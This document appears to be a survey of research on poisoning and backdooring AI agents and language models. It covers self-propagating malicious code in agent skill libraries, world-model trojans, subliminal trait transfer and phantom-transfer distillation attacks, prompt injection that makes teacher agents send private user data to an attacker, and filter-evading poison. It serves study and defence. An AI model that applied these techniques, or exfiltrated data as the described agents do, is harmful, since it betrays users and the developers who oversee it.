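Some coding agents save the tools they write in a library and consult it when they write new ones. Many of these libraries also accept contributions from the public. In earlier attacks on these libraries, the agent had to run the attacker's own tool, so removing that tool stopped the attack. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *EVOMAL* that an agent may instead copy the malicious part into a tool it writes.

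The researchers added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones. Each contained a harmful function inside code that looked like required boilerplate, which programmers often copy without much thought. For each task, the agent received the five most similar skills as examples, then wrote and saved a new skill. The main measure, the self-poisoning rate, is the share of tasks on which the agent saved a new skill containing the planted pattern.

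On 153 software tasks, the rate ranged from 20.3% to 41.8% across six models, which was 18 to 32 percentage points higher than in a control where the planted skills had neither the boilerplate nor the harmful function. Nearly all the copies also ran the harmful code, inside a sandbox with fake credentials. The boilerplate made copying more likely, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model with the highest rate, still copied the harmful function on 11.1% of tasks without it. With one planted skill instead of eight, the rate on the same model was 19.6%.

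Rewriting the skills' descriptions to suit one kind of task raised the rate further, to 86.7% in the most extreme case. However, that figure comes from only 15 tasks, and the control for the same model and tasks gave 46.7%, so the measure evidently also includes some harmless copying.

Wu and colleagues then ran the agents for five more rounds, replacing half the library with newly written skills each time, and removed the original malicious skills after the first round. Three of the six models stayed infected. With Qwen3-Coder-Next the self-poisoning rate even rose, to 68%. The researchers explain this with the arithmetic of epidemics. The average number of new infected skills that each infected skill produces per round is

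$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

where *c* is the chance that the agent copies the pattern from a skill it retrieves, *q* is how often tasks retrieve that skill in a round, and φ is the share of new skills that survive in the library. If *c* and φ are both one half, a skill that three tasks retrieve produces 0.75 infected successors and the infection dies out. With six retrievals it produces 1.5 and the infection grows. Qwen wrote general-purpose tools that kept turning up on unrelated tasks. DeepSeek copied the most, but its tools were so specific that later tasks stopped retrieving them and the infection collapsed. The formula had predicted that DeepSeek's infection would spread, so it is a useful explanation and a less reliable forecast.

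The simplest defence was four lines in the agent's standing instructions, telling it to distrust this sort of compulsory boilerplate and not to reproduce it. The self-poisoning rate fell to at most 1.8% in the main tests, and the highest rate in any test was 6.7% (one task out of 15). The agents completed about as many tasks as before. When Wu and colleagues reworded the boilerplate or hid the harmful code in a part the tool needed, the rate was still 1.3% or less. These results are encouraging, but they designed both the defence and the attempts to beat it, and the defence relies on the same model that the attack influences. Their stricter alternative is to keep agent-written skills out of circulation until a curator has signed them.

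The attacker in this study has very plausible access, since they only need to publish to an open library. The agent's working conditions are less typical. It had to write a reusable tool for every task and could read the library's skills but not run them, which gave it ample opportunity to copy them. The researchers also selected tasks that suited such tools. DeepSeek's rate was 41.8% on those tasks but 25.8% on the full set of 500. An agent that writes new tools only occasionally would presumably spread the infection more slowly. However, Wu and colleagues found comparable rates when they moved the attack to two widely used coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code.

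### Backdoors planted through rewards

Research on agents that learn from rewards started with game-playing and control programs. In TrojDRL, an early attack, the attacker altered a small part of the training data and the matching rewards so the agent learned a hidden response to a trigger. *SleeperNets* (2024) adjusted the false rewards as training went on, which made the attacker's chosen action the best whenever the trigger appeared. Its simulated tasks included car racing, merging onto a motorway and trading bitcoin.

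For both attacks, the attacker must be able to change what the agent observes and what reward it receives while it trains. An insider or the supplier of a simulator might be able to do this, but an ordinary user would not. The theorem on reward poisoning also shows that in some tasks no small amount of falsification is enough. Users can influence rewards in products that train on their votes or reactions, and the simulated feedback logs of Hillel and colleagues are closer to that situation than a falsified car race is.

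The newest experiments, from 2026, attack the agent's learned model of how the world responds to actions, which earlier work mostly did not target.

### Corrupting the model of the world

A world model is a learned simulator. It turns an observation *o* into a compact internal state *z*, and predicts which state will follow each possible action *a*:

$$z_t = e(o_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

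Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish two ways of acting on a world model's predictions. Before each action, a planner can use the model to predict the results of many action sequences, then start on the one with the best predicted result. Alternatively, the developer can use experience simulated by the model to train a policy, the function that chooses the agent's actions. The finished policy may never use the model's predictions again, but it can keep the biases it learned from them.

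An attacker can change which action an agent takes in a given state by corrupting its policy directly, or by corrupting its world model and letting the agent's own training find the action that looks best under the false predictions. Replacing a corrupted world model immediately fixes an agent that plans with it. If the developer trained a policy on the model, they have to replace the model and then retrain the policy, because retraining on the corrupted model would teach the policy the same fault again.

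Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, demonstrated such an attack on simulated robots. They altered a world model so that a visual trigger made it output one particular internal state. Around that state, the model predicted that the attacker's chosen action would keep things stable and that any other action would lead to lasting failure. The victim then trained a new policy on clean data without ever seeing the trigger. Because of the model's predictions, the policy still learned the attacker's action for that state.

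| Task | Sound model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 958 | 961 | 42 |
| Cheetah robot, running | 874 | 861 | 0.7 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 697 | 519 | 209 |
| Two-legged robot, running | 491 | 445 | 40 |

The figures are average scores. The trigger barely affected agents with a sound world model, so the collapse did not come from a confusing image. In the last row, the victim trained for a goal the attacker had not prepared for. The trigger still ruined performance, but only four of the six joints moved as the attacker intended. The four-legged robot lost a quarter of the normal score, which might have alerted a developer who had a sound model for comparison.

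Moderate further training on clean data left the backdoor working, and training hard enough to remove it substantially damaged normal performance. But the attacker must fully control a world model that the victim downloads, know whether the victim will plan with it or train a policy on it, and be able to put the trigger in front of the camera. Riaño and colleagues added their triggers to the images or inside the simulator and did not test printed or physical ones. They also had few published world models to choose from, so their result is mainly a warning about a supply chain that is still forming.

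*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used an object placed in the scene as the trigger, again in simulation. The attack changed only the world model, and the agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance. They could keep taking the attacker's action after the object had disappeared, whereas Riaño and colleagues' planner returned to its original goal at once. In *TrojanWorld*, the attacker supplies the world model for a policy or planner that is already fixed, which is easier than making an attack that survives the victim's own training.

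An attacker without control of the world model could poison the data that updates it. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, assumed that a robot's owner fine-tunes its world model on 5,000 recorded steps and that the attacker can falsify the outcomes of 10% of them. Average scores fell by between 4% and 25% across 12 tasks, which is far less damage than a backdoor caused. Random changes to the data did more harm than the carefully chosen ones on two tasks, and about twice as much on one of these, pushing an object.

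A detector that looks for a build-up of unusual steps did little better than chance at spotting the changes in the two tasks where Hu and colleagues tried it. A defence that discards the steps with the largest prediction errors made the results worse on a walking task, possibly because it discarded unaltered data. In the main tests the attacker could rewrite the robot's logs and had full knowledge of the victim's model, so the results show what an insider with that access could do.

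### A defence that learns along with the attacks

A fixed detector will fall behind if attacks keep changing. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for groups of language-model agents that exchange messages and share a memory. Three small detectors adapt quickly to new attacks, while a description of normal behaviour changes about ten times more slowly, so that the system does not learn to treat a sudden attack as normal. Another component flags anything unlike known attacks.

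Zhang and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds against prompt injection, misuse of tools and poisoned memory. The attacks were stable at first. Then new variants arrived every five rounds while the honest agents' behaviour also shifted, and in the last 30 rounds the attacks were of unfamiliar types. For poisoned memory, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | Stable attacks | New variants | Unfamiliar types |
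|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 54.2% | 63.2% |
| INFA-GUARD, the best fixed detector | 6.1% | 25.5% | 42.3% |
| INFA-GUARD with simple continual updates | 5.5% | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| OpenEvoShield | 4.3% | 10.2% | 13.0% |

OpenEvoShield detected 61.8% of the unfamiliar attacks across all categories, compared with 3.1% for the fixed detector. By the end, OpenEvoShield raised false alarms on 4.8% of honest agents. Much of the improvement on poisoned memory came from updating at all, as the third row shows.

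The test favoured the defence because, after each round, the detectors learned from the correct answer about whether an attack had taken place, which a company under attack would not have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers also did not know how the defence worked, though they had the advantage of already controlling an agent inside the group. The paper's checklist describes a different system, called PropGuard, which is another reason for caution.

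An obvious adaptive attack would target the slowly updated description of normal behaviour. This description is based on a running average with a boundary around it, much like the moving sphere that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006. In the paper's examples, each round moves the average by between 0.01% and 0.04% of the distance to the newest observation. At the lower rate, an attacker who stayed at the boundary in every round would need about 10,000 rounds to shift the centre by one radius. The low rate slows gradual poisoning, but it equally slows adaptation to legitimate changes in behaviour. Over the 100 rounds of the test, the average could have moved at most about 4% of the way to a new pattern. Zhang and colleagues credit these updates with keeping false alarms low, but such small updates can hardly have made much difference. The same module contains a language model that scores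 how normal each agent's messages look, and this may be the main reason false alarms stayed low.

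## Experiments in which one AI model corrupts another's training

Much of the data that models train on now comes from other models, through distillation, so an attacker need not write poison by hand. Hard distillation trains the student model only on text that its teacher produced. Soft distillation trains it on the probability that the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which is much more information than the text alone.

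Developers distil mainly to save money. A strong model can write examples that experts would otherwise be paid to write, and a small student is much cheaper to run than its teacher. *Malice in Agentland* describes how agent developers distil by sending a powerful teacher agent to browse websites and use tools, then fine-tuning a cheaper agent on the records. If a developer doesn't fully trust the teacher, the obvious precaution is to filter its output before training on it.

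### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a filter may not be enough. Their main experiment, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, had four steps:

1. They instructed a language model to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers.
3. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
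4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, on the remaining numbers.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with other animals and with trees, and with computer code in place of numbers. They also fine-tuned a teacher to behave harmfully in general, and its students picked up this behaviour from number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Step-by-step solutions to maths problems had the same effect, although the researchers had kept only correct and harmless ones. Neither language-model classifiers nor the researchers themselves could reliably find the traits when they examined the data.

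The effect mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not the open model Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

### Why shared starting parameters matter

Consistent with this pattern, Cloud and colleagues proved that if student and teacher start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student towards the teacher.

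A model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose both parameters start at 0, the model's numbers depend on *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls depends on *b* alone. Giving the teacher a love of owls raises its *b* to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. When the student is trained to match that output, gradient descent raises both parameters equally, because they affect the sum equally, and stops when each reaches 0.05. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers. A student of a different design might produce its numbers from *a* − *b*. To match the same output, it would raise *a* and lower *b*, and would then favour owls less than it did at the start.

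In general, let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how each parameter affects each output on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

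$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. If the two models have different starting parameters, their matrices differ, so the expression is not a square and can have either sign.

The proof covers one small training step towards the teacher's exact outputs. In the owl experiment, the student took many steps and learned from sampled numbers, which carry much less information about the teacher. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* notes that the effect is expected when the student learns from the teacher's exact output probabilities (soft distillation) but surprising when it learns only from samples (hard distillation).

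Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for language models. A steering vector is a fixed quantity that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. An instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar one. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. For four animals, the vector did not change the model's answers, and students did not acquire a preference for those animals.

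### The adapter objection

Most of these experiments on open models used a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a weight matrix $W_0$ directly, it trains a small addition, the adapter:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α scales the addition. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

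Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences using LoRA adapters of many ranks. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning in three models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that even the standard method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models tested. If these results hold generally, developers who train every parameter face little risk from this effect.

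Nief and colleagues' second finding concerns the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, such as a sentence that names the model and its maker. The table shows how often students of a teacher model that favoured wolves named wolves, depending on the system prompt during training and during the test. Each row uses the rank with the strongest matched result.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
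|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The unmatched figures barely change with rank, so they probably reflect how often the model names wolves under each prompt regardless of the training. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, they recovered most of the effect. The student had apparently learned to express the preference only when the context included text it had seen in training.

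Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that they got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is undisclosed.

### Transfer without an adapter

The argument about rank has not held up. Nief and colleagues compared all ranks at a single learning rate, but low-rank adapters need a higher learning rate. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased to 256. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

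Training up to 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences was less effective than training on new ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many free parameters can memorise a small dataset, but that with enough distinct examples, it is simpler to reproduce whatever made the teacher write them. The hidden preference also transferred more strongly when training penalised the student for moving away from its starting point, even though this penalty is an intuitive defence that should limit side effects. Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so the percentages show the strongest transfer found, which a typical training run might not produce.

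In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters. To test whether the student and teacher must share a starting point, they also trained students on numbers from teachers with different initial parameters, pretraining data or architecture. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median rise among those students.

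| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually very small. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student model's language ability.

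Soft distillation worked across models more often, in 26 of 30 pairs. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the training signal in a related test, transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared from one Pythia model to a larger one. Much of what transfers between models in soft distillation is therefore a preference visible in the teacher's probabilities, which filtering the text alone cannot remove.

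The finding about context is harder to dismiss. Feng and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so their study did not test it. The models in Tang and colleagues' study had no chat training, so they had no default system prompt, which suggests that a shared prompt is not always necessary. In any case, a company that trains and runs its model with the same system prompt supplies the matching context itself.

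Gisler and colleagues told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Student models trained on the rest favoured the teacher's animal more than students of a neutral teacher did, by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The effect was under three points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Even when the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points. This is good evidence that hidden traits can pass between models through ordinary prose, but the students were trained through OpenAI's service, so it does not show whether full fine-tuning would have the same effect.

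### From accident to attack

In all these experiments the researchers chose the teacher's trait, but they did not design the numbers or paraphrases to carry it. A company could pass on a fault by accident in much the same way, by distilling a model whose fault it had not noticed, even if it filtered the output. Cloud and colleagues give the example of a teacher that has learned to earn rewards by cheating. The experiments show that such transmission is possible, mostly for simple preferences and between copies of one model, but none documents a case in a commercial product.

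A deliberate attacker has a harder task, because they may not know which model the victim will train and must expect the training data to be filtered. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for these conditions. A teacher model with a hidden instruction to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, gives brief answers to ordinary prompts. The researchers use about 100 text patterns to remove direct and indirect references to the target. A language model that has been told about the attack then rates each remaining answer three times, and the researchers drop any answer in which it detects any favouritism. The remaining data looks like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

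The attack worked for nearly every combination of two teachers, four students and four targets, including with Google's Gemma-3 as the teacher and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the student. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, after training on Gemma-3's answers, named the target when asked 50 questions about its favourites. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Answers filtered by a judge that knows the attack | All answers paraphrased |
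|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With only 50 questions, small differences mean little. Paraphrasing helped somewhat, but none of the 11 defences tested stopped the attack consistently. One classifier, trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets, reduced the attack's success rate for Stalin to zero in a smaller GPT model. Draganov and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made their student models favour Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan.

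Phantom transfer probably works differently from the number experiments. The teacher's answers seem to keep faint traces of meaning, such as British phrases like "bin liners", which any model trained on enough English could associate with Britain. This would explain why the attack works across model families and is most effective with open-ended questions, which leave more room for such traces. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often identify the hidden preference by reading the data. This is consistent with the filters' failure if each answer contains very little evidence of the preference. A developer might then recognise a poisoned dataset without being able to tell which answers to delete, and would do better to discard the whole dataset.

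The attack works between different models, which answers the objection that a trait passes only between copies of one model. It only partly answers the objection about adapters, because Feng and colleagues found that it was weaker under full fine-tuning than with an adapter of any rank. Poisoned answers must also make up a large share of the training data. In one test, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the proportion mattered rather than the number. The main experiments used only poisoned answers, which is feasible for an attacker who supplies the whole dataset but not for one who slips a few documents into a large corpus.

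### Spread between agents in conversation

Traits can also spread between agents without any training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six copies of one model in a chain. They instructed the first to favour a three-digit number and to pass that preference on. They had chosen the number because it made the model more likely to name a certain animal. After the conversation, all six agents named the animal more often than before, although the effect weakened along the chain. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. Talking about random numbers also raised the rate, but by less than talking about the chosen numbers. In a second test, biasing the first agent could make later ones less truthful.

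No parameters changed, so this does not address the adapter objection. The bias would outlast the conversation only if an agent saved it to memory or a developer trained a model on the records. The mixture of models in a real system may also limit the bias's spread, since each model associates different numbers with a given idea.

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), an agent spread goals or beliefs by openly arguing for them in ordinary messages, and other agents saved them in files that remained after their context was cleared. The ideas did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas.

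### A teacher agent misled by its environment

*Malice in Agentland* shows how a third party can use distillation to make agents take harmful actions. The agents browsed the web or used customer service tools, and the attacker wanted them to send private user information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared. The attacker could poison the training records directly, or publish a base model with a backdoor that the developer then fine-tunes on clean data. The attacker could also plant instructions in a web page or tool result, which the teacher agent obeys while collecting data. The student is then trained on the record of the teacher's actions. This third method is a prompt injection that requires no access to the dataset or to either model, and its effect persists because the student learns to obey the instructions.

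| Method | Task | Dose | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | Tool use | 100 records (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Poisoned records | Web browsing | 454 records (1%) | 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model | Tool use | 50% of earlier training data, then up to 5,000 clean examples | above 90% |
| Backdoored base model | Web browsing | 25% of earlier training data, then thousands of clean examples | 100% |
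| Poisoned environment | Tool use | 200 records (5%) | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | Web browsing | 1,242 records (2.3%) | 91.65% |

The attack's success rate rose sharply past a threshold number of poisoned records. In the tool-use test, 40 poisoned records had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned records, the attack succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time in models with 7 to 32 billion. The adapter objection does not apply to the direct poisoning tests, because they used full fine-tuning. It would matter little even if they had used adapters, because these records show the harmful action openly.

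Even before training, the planted instructions worked on the students in 17% of tool-use tasks and 41% of web tasks. Training on the poisoned records raised these rates to 100% and 91.65%. Some of the increase might come from fine-tuning in general, and a comparison with students trained on clean records would show whether it does. The poisoned students also became better at their ordinary work, with the share of tasks completed in the tool-use test rising from 23% to 44%. Performance tests would therefore not have revealed the attack, as was also true of the poisoned coding models.

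Most of the defences failed. Four guard models screened the directly poisoned records and caught at most 7.8% of them. The one with the highest detection rate also flagged half of the clean tool-use records, apparently because customer-service tasks contain many addresses and card numbers. Another guard caught 69.3% of the records from poisoned web pages with no false alarms. But it missed 372, and 225 poisoned records had been enough for some attacks to succeed in the direct poisoning test. For the backdoored base models, the researchers tried a method that checks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and all harmless web tasks.

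General-purpose models that judged each action in context gave mixed results. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action in the web test with no false alarms, but in the tool-use test it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. Many tasks normally involve sending data to a server, so a judge can recognise data theft only by comparing the action with the user's request and the agent's earlier steps.

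## Tests of training methods designed to resist poison

The guard models in *Malice in Agentland* missed most of the poisoned records, but they weren't designed to look for poison. Other researchers have developed training methods that are designed to resist it. Some filter the data before the model learns from it, some limit what the model can learn from a poisoned example, and some check each change to the parameters. Unlike splitting the data and voting, these methods train only one or two models, so they are practical for large networks. Most lack a proof of robustness, so confidence in them depends on how hard people have tried to break them.

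### Filtering by the main direction of variation

A filter needs some property that poisoned examples share and honest ones lack. The raw data often shows none, because a trigger can be a few pixels or one word. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked instead at how a trained network represents the data. Their algorithm for image classifiers has five steps:

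1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every training image of one class through the network and record the numbers that a late layer produces. This list of numbers, $r_i$, is the image's representation.
3. Subtract the class average $\bar r$ from each representation and find the direction *v* in which the results vary most.
4. Give each image the score $s_i = ((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v)^2$.
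5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected. After doing this for every class, train a new network on the rest.

The method relies on the trigger leaving a strong mark on the representation, since the trigger alone decides the label. If poison makes up a share ε of the class, and its average representation lies at a distance Δ from the honest average, then it adds

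$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2$$

to the variance in that direction. The main direction reliably points at the poison only if this amount exceeds the natural variance of the honest images, σ². With 5% poison, Δ must be at least 4.6σ, and with 0.1% it must be about 32σ. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model were 0.00016% of its corpus. At that share, the distance would have to be about 790σ, so a filter of this kind has little chance with a whole pretraining corpus.

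Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images in a class of about 5,000. In most tests it removed nearly all the poisoned images, and the backdoor largely stopped working in the retrained network. A defender who expects up to 500 poisoned images discards 750 images, including at least 250 clean ones, and must train the network twice.

Text generators don't sort their inputs into classes, so a defence can't compare examples within a class. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead compare the responses in the fine-tuning data. They describe each response by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other responses, and report that poisoned responses form compact clusters. The method suits attacks that teach the model one fixed answer, but an attacker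 who uses a language model to vary the answers would presumably produce looser clusters.

A defender can rewrite all suspicious examples instead of deleting them, hoping to remove the trigger. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes such a defence and argues for acting early because there is no known effective way to remove a backdoor from a deployed model. Chen and colleagues object that rewriting can lower the quality of the data and even introduce new triggers.

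All filters that judge examples one at a time can also miss poison that works only when mixed with clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor. The same examples planted a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains the trigger, the model can't tell whether the bad behaviour goes with the trigger, the task or the format. Clean examples have the same task and format but neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore find it harmless, then add it to a dataset where it plants a backdoor.

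### Attacks designed to pass the filter

The best-known evidence against filters is *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. They attacked simple classifiers protected by several common filters. Different filters flag points that lie far from the centre of their class, lie far from their nearest neighbours, fall outside the main directions of the data, or fit the model badly.

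The attacks use a search program to look for the most damaging points that the filter would accept. They also place the poisoned points close together, which helps them get past several filters at once. Each poisoned point has others nearby, so it does not look isolated. A large enough clump also pulls the model towards fitting it, so its points no longer stand out as badly fitted. It can also create one of the main directions in which the data vary.

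With poison making up 3% of the data, the attacks raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron company emails from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks, which were not designed to get past the defences, failed against them, so tests using only those attacks would have made the defences look effective.

Koh and colleagues did not defeat spectral signatures with a clump of poisoned points. The filter based on main directions that they tested removes points that lie outside those directions, whereas spectral signatures remove the points that lie furthest along the main one. Spectral signatures could easily catch a clump that escapes the other filter, and so could Chen and colleagues' search for compact clusters. Running several filters therefore makes the attacker's task harder, but not impossible. Qi, Xie and colleagues (*Revisiting the Assumption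 of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, 2023) defeated spectral signatures and similar filters by adding decoys, which are images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to combine the trigger with other features of the image, so the poisoned images no longer form a separate group.

A test on old attacks proves little because the designer chose the filter after seeing those attacks, while a real attacker chooses an attack after seeing the filter. Designers also tend to be poor at attacking their own work. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences against inputs that fool a trained model, although the designers had tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence.

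An attack can also get past defences it wasn't designed to evade. According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, four established defences failed to remove ProAttack, a backdoor attack on language models that needs only a handful of poisoned samples, consistently across all the datasets. The defences included pruning the network and translating the text into another language and back, and some of the four lowered accuracy on clean data. The researchers instead propose defending with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that uses small adapters. But Feng and colleagues found that phantom transfer was stronger with an adapter than under full fine-tuning, so a developer who chose adapters to stop one attack could make another more effective.

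### Poison that the model learns too fast

Filtering would not have to be perfect if training could keep the remaining poison from affecting the model. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) builds on the observation that image classifiers learn poisoned examples much faster than clean ones. A classifier can learn to label poisoned images from the trigger alone, whereas recognising a dog takes many features.

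Early in training, their method replaces the loss ℓ of each example with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

where γ is a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. While an example's loss is above γ, training reduces it as usual. Once the loss falls below γ, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Honest examples end up hovering around the threshold. Poisoned ones drop so quickly that many get well below it and stay there, which widens the gap between the two groups. The program then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. Late in training, it lowers the loss on everything else while raising it on this 1%, so the model unlearns whatever those examples taught.

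The program needs to catch only some of the poisoned examples. With 50,000 images, of which 5,000 are poisoned, it sets aside just 500. If most of those 500 contain the trigger, unlearning them breaks the link between trigger and label, so the other 4,500 or so poisoned images lose their effect too. Li and colleagues tested the method against ten attacks, and the resulting models were about as accurate as models trained on clean data.

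All ten attacks were older than the defence, and none had to be hard to learn. An attacker who knows the method can use a fainter or more varied trigger, which the model learns more slowly. Qi and colleagues' decoys should have a similar effect, because they force the network to learn something more complicated than the trigger. A backdoor that is learned more slowly may also be less reliable, so the defence could still make the attacker's task harder.

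The idea is harder to apply to language models. Pretraining usually goes through most of its text only once, so a program cannot watch a document's loss fall over many passes. It can do so in fine-tuning, but Jiang, Lyu and colleagues describe efficient defence during training as largely unexplored in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, since most methods act only after training.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, also limit what a language model can learn from poison. They found internal features that different backdoors share. Suppressing these features made attacks less successful, and amplifying them produced the attackers' behaviour on clean prompts. During fine-tuning, their method deletes the part of the model's activity that contains these features, so a new backdoor cannot use them. This should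 work as long as new backdoors resemble known ones, but an attacker could search for a backdoor that uses other features, much as Koh and colleagues searched for points that a filter would accept.

### Steering poison into a removable block

A more unusual approach lets the model learn the backdoor but controls where in the model this happens. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes such a method from October 2026. The researchers added several specialised blocks to a language model and divided the work between them so that the malicious behaviour collected in one block. Before deploying the model, the developer disables that block by setting a single control parameter to zero, without having to find the trigger or retrain the model.

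The researchers tested the method on four families of models and two types of task, against three kinds of attack. In most tests the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%, and the quality of ordinary answers changed little. Antipov reports no attack designed to keep the backdoor out of the removable block, so these results apply only to attackers who do not expect the method.

A close relative is gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Ordinary training uses each example to update all the parameters. Gradient routing multiplies the update by a mask *m(x)* that depends on the example:

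$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x)$$

Here ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The example cannot change parameters where the mask is 0, and it changes parameters where the mask is 1 as usual.

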